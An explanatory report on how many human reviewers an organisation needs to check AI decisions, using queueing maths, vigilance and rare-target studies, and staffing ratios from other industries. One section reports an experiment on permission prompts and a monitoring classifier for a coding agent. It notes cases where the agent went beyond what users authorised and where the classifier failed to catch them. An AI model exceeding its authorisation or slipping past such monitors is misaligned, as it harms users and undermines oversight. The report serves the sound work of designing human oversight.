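A clerk who spends 70% of each hour on claims has 42 minutes for them, enough for about eight at five minutes each. The manager who expected 12 an hour was planning for 100%, which left no time to ask a colleague a question or to spend seven minutes on a claim.

Cummings and Mitchell explain that people reach their limit before every minute is full because they can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive together have to queue. A simple formula for how many vehicles one person can supervise doesn't include this waiting time. It divides the time a vehicle can run without attention by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adds one. If AI agents each work for 20 minutes before they need five minutes of help, the formula gives 20/5 + 1, or five agents per supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting to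 the time a person spends on it. If each agent waits five minutes on average, the result drops to 20/10 + 1, or three.

In a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by up to 67%. The main cause was that operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. Even when operators handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. An organisation that assigns one employee to a group of agents should therefore allow time for noticing problems as well as fixing them.

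The 70% figure applies only partly to office work, because a claim does not get worse while it waits, as an aircraft's situation does. High utilisation makes queues longer, but that does not establish that a clerk is less accurate at 75% than at 65%. Some studies also use the threshold without testing it. Cummings and colleagues modelled a dispatcher for a North Carolina toll road, based partly on interviews, and simulated an eight-hour shift 2,000 times. The dispatcher was about 76% busy on an ordinary day, before any self-driving vehicles added to the work. They concluded that even a little extra work would probably overload one person, but they had no data on dispatchers' errors and used the 70% limit as a planning assumption.

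This research has not produced a single number of systems per person either. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* puts earlier estimates at anywhere from two to 12 vehicles and attributes the spread mainly to studies that mixed watching vehicles with intervening in them. In its own experiment, 24 people only watched, with between three and nine simulated vehicles each. Coventry University, where the researchers work, reported that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. That figure applies to the watching part of the job, and an employee who also has to fix what went wrong will manage fewer.

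### Too few faults to find

A reviewer with a light workload can still miss faults because they are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a noisy background, and missed it much more often when tools rarely appeared. The laboratory task imitated searching luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours, where the target is nearly always absent.

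Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe then tested the effect on mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article about their study, reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. Since the cancers were the same, the difference comes from how often the readers met one. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on one study. They also think that in most of life it is sensible to look hardest for what is usually there.

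In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but responded too quickly. If some of these misses happened the same way, low frequency is not always the cause, and an undo function would recover many of them. The benefits office could give clerks a few minutes to take back a decision before it becomes final, but this would not help a clerk who never opened the document with the error in it.

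#### Rare kinds of fault among common ones

One in five proposals on the office's referred claims is wrong, but reviewers who are good at finding faults in general can still be bad at finding a particular rare kind. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, studied millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of those items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

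Radiologists have more at stake than game players, but they too search for rare targets. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, and architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

Suppose the AI system sometimes confuses two claimants with the same name, and this happens in 0.15% of referred claims. At 40 claims an hour, one such claim reaches the office about every 17 hours. If four clerks share the queue, each sees one about every 67 hours of review, which is less than once a week. The clerks would see wrong incomes every day and could become very good at spotting them without ever learning to check the date of birth. An overall detection rate would hide this because it mostly reflects common faults. The office needs separate rates for the kinds of fault that would do the most harm, and a fixed rule in the software may be a better check for the rarest ones.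 Planting known faults trains clerks and makes a rare kind more frequent, but only while the planting continues.

Faults of every kind may be rare in the sample drawn from the 160 decisions that nobody otherwise reads. If 1% of the sampled decisions are wrong, a clerk who reads 50 a day will find no fault on most days. Random sampling is the right way to estimate how often the system errs, but it does little to keep a clerk alert. A small office can mix the sample into the referred claims so that no one spends a whole morning on the sample alone.

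#### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

EU airport security rules set a limit similar to Bainbridge's half hour for watching a quiet display. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes without a break. They must then do no image review for at least ten minutes. The rule applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The regulation sets the same limit for hold baggage and a similar one for cargo. It also makes a supervisor responsible for the make-up of the team and the quality of its work.

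A screener who follows the airport rule exactly reviews images for 40 minutes an hour, or 67% of the time. This is close to the 70% ceiling from the vehicle studies only by coincidence. The airport rule limits how long a person looks without stopping, while a utilisation ceiling limits the share of time spent working, however long each stretch is. A clerk who works for five hours and then has two hours free is 71% busy but gets no rest during the five hours, when it is needed.

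The 20-minute figure is open to question. CASRA (2023), a Swiss organisation that researches security screening, had officers who screen cabin baggage remotely inspect images for up to an hour. The results suggested that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers may stop early when their concentration fades. Officers in the trial could judge their own state, but at a busy checkpoint a tired officer might keep going to avoid holding up the queue. Letting officers stop early therefore works only if a colleague is ready to take over.

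*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from Basel, combines a 60-minute experiment on breaks and the frequency of targets with a four-month field study of working screeners. Research on AI review needs both kinds of study, because a short experiment can isolate a cause, but it takes months of ordinary work to learn whether the effect lasts despite habit, bad days and staff shortages.

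Claims work is less monotonous than baggage screening. The facts differ from file to file, and a clerk has to read each one and act on it. A 20-minute limit would probably be too strict for the referred claims. It is better suited to work where the cases look alike and pass quickly, such as confirming matches between photographs of faces.

### Too little time per case

In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on limiting how much people have to review, Naito (2026) calculates the review workload by multiplying the number of outputs in a period by the reviewer time each one needs. If the workload exceeds the reviewer time available, some outputs go unread or all of them get a shallower reading.

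If the benefits office sent all 200 claims an hour to four clerks, the claims would need 1,000 minutes of work and the clerks would have 240. They could read 48 claims properly and leave 152 unread, or spend 72 seconds on each claim. A manager may prefer the second option because every file would carry a reviewer's name, but 72 seconds is hardly enough to open two documents and compare them. With the first option, the office at least knows which decisions nobody has checked.

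The Los Angeles court has a milder form of the problem. Its staff have about four minutes for a request that took trained law students 14.1 minutes to recheck. The students were annotating carefully and had no queue, so experienced staff may need less time, but probably not 70% less.

#### Patent examiners

The best evidence on how having less time affects decisions comes from patent examiners, who search for earlier inventions and decide whether an application deserves protection. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied examiners who were promoted and given fewer hours for each application. According to Naito's summary, these examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

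This kind of evidence has an advantage over a comparison of busy and quiet offices, where the work itself may differ, because the time allowance changes at a known moment. Promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor reads the work, so time is probably the main cause but may not be the only one. The examiners were also judging applications written by people, years before a language model could have written them.

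An examiner who searches less finds less to object to, so haste produces approvals. This matters for AI review because the benefits clerk, who loses time with every rejection, has a similar incentive to approve. Airports handle doubtful cases the other way. A screener who cannot tell whether a cabin bag contains a prohibited article must reject it or screen it again. An office can copy this by having clerks hold any claim they could not finish checking. Holding a claim delays someone's money, so the office also needs the provisional payment for people in hardship.

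#### Why hurried review looks successful

A shortage of time is hard to see in an office's own records. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and reviewers who miss more errors also record fewer. Suppose eight of the 40 referred claims each hour have a wrong proposal. If clerks catch 75% of the errors, they log six corrections and miss two errors. If a shorter time allowance cuts the detection rate to 50%, they log four corrections and miss four errors. The manager sees fewer corrections and quicker decisions, and may conclude that the system has improved and the clerks need even less time.

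Two checks can show whether reviewers are missing errors. Planting known faults in the files measures the detection rate directly, and a second, unhurried reading of a few finished claims shows what the first reader missed. How long a file stays open is a weaker signal. Ten seconds is too short for anyone to have read it, but five minutes may include time spent on something else, such as a phone call.

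### One dangerous command among the permission prompts

There is less evidence on these limits among people who check an AI system's actions. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a large experiment on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its manual mode uses prior approval, so the agent asks for permission before it runs a command. A long session may contain dozens of these requests.

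Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval caused no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

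Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, which uses a classifier model to allow or block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals and the figures of 800 and six, and the other two cells follow by subtraction. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, instead of six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

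Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who approve quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain part of the drop.

The experiment does not separate the possible causes. The dangerous command was rare, as in the baggage and mammogram studies. Testers had many prompts to answer and wanted to get on with a coding task. They may also have been tired, or have learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another. Anthropic does not report how long testers spent on each prompt, so the effect of time per case is unknown. To find the cause, an office would have to vary one condition at a time, for example by showing the same number of prompts but making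 more of them dangerous.

#### What users do in practice

Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with habitual approval. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts. Like the Spanish police officers' 95%, the 97% proves little by itself, since most commands are probably safe. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, cover more work, and concern something the user cares about. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% shows that they read plans and have opinions on them, not that they would notice a dangerous step.

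Many users had also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some kinds of shell command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An employer that relies on prompts as a safeguard should find out how many of its staff still see them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

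#### How far the result carries

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells both the agent and the automated check that performed better, and it published the results to explain why auto mode would become the default. It also selected the dangerous commands or had them selected, and a "clearly dangerous" command may be easier for a classifier to catch than a subtle one. An independent team should repeat the experiment before anyone assumes the 89% figure applies to automated checking in general.

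A system that blocks everything would catch every harmful command, so the catch rate should be read alongside the share of harmless actions blocked. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real harmless actions. In the same test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. There is no figure for how many safe prompts the 1,053 testers refused.

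The testers were not trained reviewers and were not working on their own projects. They had little to lose if the command deleted something, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with a live database, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment therefore measures how well people catch danger when approval is a side task. A benefits clerk whose main job is to decide claims, who finds an error in one claim in five and has five minutes to check each, should do much better than 13.6%.

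The office could lose that advantage if it replaced its software with an agent. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions on each referred claim and asks permission for every one. The 40 claims would produce 800 prompts an hour, so each of the four clerks would have to answer 200, with 18 seconds for each, and nearly all of the prompts would be harmless. A clerk would pass the fiftieth prompt after 15 minutes. Reviewing all the changes to a claim together, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would bring each clerk back to ten decisions an hour. Rules would then block the few unacceptable actions, such as paying into an unconfirmed bank account, more reliably than the individual prompts did.

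### Standards, findings and tests on AI

The limits differ in legal force and in how much evidence supports them, so a manager who writes them into a policy should make those differences clear.

| Limit or finding | Status | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| About one alarm per ten minutes | Voluntary standards and industry guidance, largely from experience | Operators in process plants |
| Worse performance above 70% utilisation | Finding from several studies | Supervisors of simulated vehicles |
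| 20 minutes of X-ray images, then ten off | Binding EU law for airports | Baggage screeners |
| More misses when targets are rare | Finding from several studies of images | Volunteers, game players, mammogram readers |
| More lenient decisions with less time | Finding from studies of one profession | Patent examiners |
| 13.6% of dangerous commands refused, and fewer late in a session | Single experiment by the seller | Paid testers checking an AI agent |

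Only the last of these studies tested people who were approving an AI system's actions. The vehicle studies also involved automation, but their operators steered missions and repaired problems rather than judging finished outputs. There is therefore no generally tested maximum number of AI decisions per reviewer per hour. Any limit an employer claims was either borrowed from another kind of work or measured in-house.

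An office can measure how pace affects the share of faults its clerks catch, but the test needs many planted faults. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% of faults caught at eight claims an hour to 65% at ten, the office would need about 330 planted faults at each pace. Comparing three paces would take about 1,000, which is too many for one office with four clerks. Several offices with the same software could share the planted claims and the results. A supplier with many customers could also organise the test, provided that the customers see the raw figures.

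## Working out how many reviewers are needed

An employer that has measured its own time per case can calculate how many reviewers it needs, even without a tested limit on decisions per hour. The calculation starts from the offered load, which is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the hours of work in each. The benefits office refers 40 claims an hour at five minutes each, so its load is 40 × 5/60, or 3.33. If the team kept up, an average of 3.33 reviewers would be busy at any moment. The unit of load is the erlang, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang. Telephone engineers worked out this arithmetic to decide how many circuits an exchange needed.

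Utilisation is the load divided by the number of reviewers. With three reviewers it is 111%, so the queue grows for as long as claims keep coming. With four it is 83%, and with five it is 67%, just under the 70% ceiling from the vehicle studies. Review capacity is the number of cases a team can review in a period at the depth the task needs. If each reviewer is busy at most 70% of the time, five can review 42 claims an hour and four can review about 34.

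### Waiting time and the Erlang C formula

Four reviewers could finish 48 claims an hour if they never paused, and only 40 arrive. Claims still have to wait, because they come in clusters and some take much longer than others. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new claim finds every reviewer busy. With $c$ reviewers and a load of $a$, it is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

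Each term $a^k/k!$ is the relative weight of having exactly $k$ claims with the team, and the top line adds up the weights of every situation in which no reviewer is free. For four reviewers, the top line is 30.9 and the weights for zero to three claims add up to 16.1, so the probability of waiting is 30.9/47.0, or 66%. The mean wait is this probability multiplied by the average review time and divided by $c-a$, the number of spare reviewers. For this team, it is 0.66 × 5/0.67, or 4.9 minutes.

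| People reviewing | Utilisation | Claims that wait | Mean wait | Claims that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | All, eventually |
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 4.9 minutes | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 1.0 minute | 0.2% |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 0.3 minutes | Almost none |

A five-minute wait does not delay a claim letter that goes out at 6 p.m., so four reviewers would be enough if waiting time were the only concern. The reasons for adding a fifth are the workload ceiling and the need for some slack at busy times. Waiting time would matter more if the office used an AI agent that stopped work until a clerk answered.

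The formula assumes that claims arrive at random at a steady average rate, that any free reviewer can take the next one and that no claim leaves the queue unreviewed. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, so with a mean of five minutes, 18% of reviews would end within a minute and 5% would last more than 15 minutes. Reviewers are unlikely to finish that many hard claims within a minute. If every review took exactly five minutes, waits would be about half as long.

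The other assumptions can cause errors in the opposite direction. If the system processes the night's applications in one batch at 9 a.m., arrivals are not random and the morning wait will be far longer than in the table. If 60 referrals an hour arrive on Mondays, the load is 5 and five reviewers cannot keep up. An office should therefore calculate the load for its busiest regular hours as well as for the average hour.

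The time per case needs the most careful measurement. If reviews take six minutes instead of five, the load rises to 4. Four reviewers then never catch up, and with five the mean wait is 3.3 minutes.

The referral rate matters as much, and it can differ widely between two systems of almost the same quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If the benefits office were choosing between two products with these review rates, its 200 claims an hour would create a load of 6.5 with the first and 4.9 with the second. To stay under 70% utilisation, the office would need ten reviewers for the first product and eight for the second, and it would miss this difference if it compared only accuracy.

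### From people at desks to people on the payroll

To keep five people reviewing at every moment, the office needs more than five on duty. If breaks take up a third of their time, as they do for airport screeners who follow the 20-minute rule exactly, it needs 5 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5 people, rounded up to eight. If leave and training take another 20% of working time, it has to employ 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 people to cover one shift.

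Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 8 × 168, or 1,344, hours on duty. At 40 hours a week, that would take 33.6 people, and with the same 20% for leave and training the office would need 42. This assumes that referrals arrive at the same rate day and night. Since the letters go out once a day, the office could leave night-time claims until the morning and schedule more reviewers then.

The number of reviewers depends heavily on the share of time set aside for breaks. A third is probably more than claims work needs, because the files vary and clerks act on each one. With ten minutes off in every hour, the office needs six people on duty and eight on the payroll. The 70% ceiling should apply only to the time between breaks, because it comes from experimental sessions and not from whole working days. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted 30 minutes each. Between breaks, the five reviewers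 are 67% busy. If the office counted breaks as well, its eight people would spend only 42% of their time on claims, and a manager might wrongly conclude that three of them were surplus.

The ten staff would handle only the 40 referred claims. If the office also reads a sample of 50 unreviewed decisions a day and runs the monthly test with 290 planted claims, the load rises to almost exactly 4. Five reviewers would then be 80% busy, so the office needs six at work, nine on duty and 12 on the payroll. Testing and sampling are easy to leave out of a staffing plan because no claimant is waiting for them.

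Dividing the work among small teams also takes more staff. Two teams of three, each taking half of the 40 claims, would have a mean wait of 1.1 minutes, slightly longer than a single team of five would have, because claims wait when their own team is busy even if someone in the other team is free. An office that wants specialists should train them to take ordinary claims as well.

When a large team shares one queue, waits can stay short even if reviewers are busy almost all the time, so waiting time is a poor guide to staffing. If the system handled 2,000 claims an hour and referred 400, the load would be 33.3, and 36 reviewers would be enough to keep the mean wait at about one minute. But each would be busy 93% of the time. Keeping that below 70% would take 48 reviewers, so a manager who used a call-centre staffing tool with a target only for waiting time would be 12 people short.

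### What rework and long cases do to the queue

An error that reviewers miss may come back later as an appeal or a complaint, which somebody has to deal with. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose attention is the scarce resource. Tasks arrive at random, and the team either does them by hand or checks a draft by AI. In the model, an AI-assisted task takes the review time plus, if an error gets through, the time to repair the damage.

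Their formula for the mean wait, a classic result for a queue with one server, multiplies three quantities. With utilisation $\rho$ and mean time per task $m$, it is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot m$$

where $v$ is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its mean. It is zero if every task takes equally long, and one for the exponential distribution. The first factor climbs steeply as utilisation approaches 100%, and the second grows when a few tasks take far longer than the rest.

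In their illustration, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the team spends half an hour on review, and in 15% of cases a missed error adds an average of 2.3 hours. The average task time falls to 51 minutes, but $v$ rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though the average task is shorter. Bartolucci and Vivo call this effect the variance wedge.

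The ranking reverses when the team is busier. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the time AI saves matters more than the variation it adds. At 0.9 tasks an hour, waits are nearly five hours by hand and just over three with AI. A trial in a quiet month could therefore show longer queues with AI, even though AI would shorten them in a busy month.

The benefits office's referred claims include eight wrong proposals an hour, and clerks who catch 75% of them miss two. If one of those two comes back as an appeal that takes a reviewer on the same team an hour, the load rises from 3.33 to 4.33, and five reviewers would be busy 87% of the time. The mean wait would rise from one minute to about 12, partly because of the extra work and partly because a few claims now take an hour. (For a team, multiplying the Erlang C wait by $(1+v)/2$ gives a good approximation.) Staying under the 70% ceiling would take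 seven reviewers.

Slower review can reduce rework enough to offset most of the time it adds. Suppose that spending six minutes on a claim instead of five would raise the detection rate from 75% to 90%. Reviewing would then take 4 staff-hours per hour, but clerks would miss 0.8 errors, and appeals would take 0.4 staff-hours. The total of 4.4 is almost the same as before, and the office would make 1.2 fewer wrong decisions an hour. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, however, each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last, and some errors are missed however long the review takes.

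Unusually long cases lengthen the queue even if the average time per claim stays the same, so an office that records only that average would not see why waits had grown. If nine claims in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the average is still five minutes and the load is still 3.33, but the mean wait roughly doubles, to about ten minutes with four reviewers and two with five.

#### Why reviewers check less when the queue is long

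Bartolucci and Vivo also model a reviewer who wants to limit both errors and delays. Checking a draft for longer makes every other task wait, so each minute of checking adds more total delay when the queue is longer. The best policy in the model is to check only drafts whose estimated risk of error is above a threshold, which rises with the delay each minute adds. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common while tasks arrive at the same rate. Reviewing them takes longer, so the queue lengthens and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, which means the reviewer now passes a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it.

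The reviewer in this model is neither tired nor biased, so training people to resist automation bias would not remove the effect. A manager can counter it by forbidding shorter reviews and by having a plan for overload, as the benefits office does. Both measures work only if the team has enough people on ordinary days, because forbidding shorter reviews makes the queue longer.

#### When AI relieves an overloaded team

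Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can let an overloaded team keep up only if review time plus expected rework time is less than the time to do the task by hand. The team must also use AI for a minimum share of its tasks. With the times in their illustration, a team that can do one task an hour by hand but receives 1.1 has to use AI for at least 61% of them. If 1.2 tasks arrive each hour, the team stays overloaded even if it uses AI for all of them.

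The model uses illustrative times, not data from a real workplace. It treats the team as one worker with a fixed capacity, which exaggerates waiting. For example, treating five benefits clerks as one person working five times as fast gives a mean wait of two minutes instead of one minute. The model also ignores seniority, so it can't show what happens if AI relieves junior staff and sends the hard cases to two experienced colleagues. Bartolucci and Vivo consider the variation in AI-assisted work the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare failures that may take months to come back. The figures also leave out rework that falls on someone else. If a separate appeals department handles the benefits office's mistakes, the office's own queue looks healthy even when its clerks miss many errors.

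### How many machines one person can supervise

Erlang's method suits a stream of cases that arrive whether or not anyone is free. It is less suited to one person looking after a fixed group of machines, because a machine that is waiting for help usually sends no further requests. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect tolerance ($NT$), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction effort ($IE$), which is roughly how long a person needs to get it working well again.

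$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE+NT}{IE} = \frac{NT}{IE}+1$$

This simple formula gave five AI agents per supervisor when each agent worked for 20 minutes and then needed five minutes of help. Each agent takes up 5/25, or a fifth, of the supervisor's time, so five agents make an offered load of one and keep the supervisor busy 100% of the time. The 70% ceiling would reduce the number to three, at 60% utilisation.

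Olsen and Goodrich warn against raising neglect tolerance for its own sake. Slowing a robot down lets a person ignore it for longer but gets less done, and a more independent robot may need longer instructions. Similarly, an AI agent that works alone for two hours and then hands over changes that take 40 minutes to check has a fan-out of 120/40 + 1, or four, which is lower than for the agents that ask for help every 20 minutes. Interaction effort also grows with the number of machines, since the person has to remember what each one was doing.

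They suggest two ways to measure fan-out. An employer can add machines until the team's results stop improving, which takes many trials. Or it can give one person more machines than anybody could manage and measure the average number working acceptably at any moment. This count is reliable for robots that visibly stop at an obstacle, but an AI agent that misreads a document keeps working, so the count would include it unless somebody checked its output.

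#### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time, $WT$, to the formula, which becomes $NT/(IE+WT)+1$. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. Operators took about 82 seconds on average to deal with an aircraft once they had selected it. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue behind others and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time when few plans needed changing and 72% when many did.

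One version of the display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the aircraft and left them waiting longer. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it still shows why a clear signal that an AI agent is stuck matters more to its supervisor than a dashboard of suggestions. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular person can handle.

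Each aircraft also had one operator, whereas agents in an office may share several supervisors. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams in which people divide the monitoring equally. If two people share six agents that each need three hours of monitoring a week, each person spends nine hours on it. In the model, everyone also spends time communicating with the rest of the team, and part-time members spend as much time on this as full-time ones. Four half-time supervisors therefore have less time for agents than two full-time ones. Even if the long-run average looks manageable, monitoring can exceed the team's capacity at the start, before the team has documented its work well. A new deployment should therefore begin with fewer agents than the formula allows.

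### Staffing rules and ratios in other industries

#### Nuclear control rooms

The United States sets a legal minimum crew for nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it published the rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), in July 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident, to ensure that licensed operators were always on shift for normal and emergency conditions. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators per shift.

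A control room needs a crew large enough for an emergency that may never happen, even though the offered load on a quiet night is close to zero and Erlang's queueing formula would justify only one person. Similarly, the benefits office should base cover for the supervisor who receives its alerts on how many people it would take to stop a faulty batch of refusals before 6 p.m.

The NRC expects greater automation and new reactor designs to change the roles and size of crews, and has guidance for judging requests for exemption from the fixed minimum. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 from a single control room, which the 1983 table does not provide for. The NRC first accepted a crew of six licensed operators and later a crew of three. NuScale supported its plan by testing crews in a simulator under demanding conditions. The simulator results alone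 do not explain the small crew, because the reactors also rely on passive cooling, which leaves operators with far fewer urgent tasks in an accident.

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial reactors that was in the federal code by July 2026, makes this kind of argument part of the ordinary process. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* distinguishes "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants, which rely on people's actions to limit an accident, from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which do not. It requires applicants for plants that rely on people to explain how the proposed number, positions and qualifications of operators will keep the plant safe in every mode of operation, and to support the explanation with human-factors analyses. An AI regulator that doesn't know the right number of reviewers for a product could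 likewise require the employer to propose one and prove that it works.

#### The British method for chemical plants

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, published a method in 2001 for assessing existing staffing at chemical plants and similar sites. A team that includes operators picks dangerous scenarios and checks whether someone is always able to watch the process and can get the information to diagnose the fault, whether helpers will arrive in time, and whether everyone can concentrate on the recovery without phone interruptions. The team then rates factors such as training and fatigue on scales from poor to good practice. The method does not calculate how many staff are needed.

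An office that fails the assessment may need a better alarm or fewer interruptions rather than another employee. The benefits office could apply the method to the afternoon when it found that the system had misread the new income form. If the only person who could hold the letters was on a break, the office would fail even if it employed ten people. The method depends on the scenarios the team thinks of, and a team under pressure to justify cuts could choose easy ones.

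#### Robotaxis

Operators of driverless taxis employ remote staff who advise the cars, for example about a blocked road, while the cars drive themselves. In 2023 Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, said it had one such assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a utilisation of 30% to 80%, which is surprisingly close to the range that the vehicle studies recommend. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

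| Setting | People on duty | Machines | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional US reactor | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| NuScale's approved plan | 3 | Up to 12 | 4 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 | 15 to 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 | About 3,000 | About 43 |

The ratios reflect how rarely the machines need help and how bad the outcome is if help comes late, not human ability. At 43 cars per person, the team would pass 70% utilisation if each car took up more than 1.6% of an assistant's time. The real allowance is higher because some of the fleet is charging or parked at any time. The figures also exclude staff who clean cars, respond at the roadside or deal with passengers.

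Robotaxi staffing ratios are a poor guide for most AI review because the human assistants handle only the problems that the cars detect and request help with. An office that used Waymo's ratio to assign 43 AI agents to one clerk would be assuming that the agents detect their own mistakes as reliably as a car detects a blocked road.

### A maximum load that slows the agents

When people run out of time to review AI agents' work, an organisation can slow the agents down. The benefits office cannot control how quickly claims arrive, but it can decide how fast its own software works. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, propose making this slowdown a fixed control. They work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government, which has not made it binding.

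The organisation sets a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. If the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. To see the limit coming, the organisation tracks the following measures:

- how long approval requests have been waiting, and how many each reviewer approves per hour;
- how long reviewers spend on each request;
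- how often they override the agents or pass a case to someone more senior;
- what share of planted errors they catch.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with agents that each submit six decisions an hour for review. At 70% utilisation, the five reviewers can check 42 five-minute decisions an hour, so seven agents can run. If one reviewer goes home ill, capacity falls to about 34 decisions an hour and two of the agents have to pause. The software therefore needs a count of the reviewers at work, which few products are likely to track unless the customer asks. The limit should also be set in minutes of review time rather than decisions, because a decision to stop a running payment may take three times as long to check as a routine one.

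Slowing or pausing the agents takes effect at once, whereas a new reviewer needs weeks of training. Slowing or pausing them also removes the incentive to check less, which a growing queue gives even careful people in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Pausing everything has a drawback, though. *Relic* (2026) describes sessions where people supervised an organisation of AI agents. Better displays helped people understand the situation faster, but the agents kept working while they were thinking. Pausing the agents gave people control but changed the way they worked together.

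A narrower pause may be enough. *Relic* lists several options, including waiting only before irreversible actions while reversible work continues, slowing selected lines of work, setting deadlines for decisions and letting another authorised member go ahead after a timeout. An office that adopts the last option should make sure that the other member is a person with time to review the decision, since automatic approval would again let software confirm decisions that nobody had finished reviewing.

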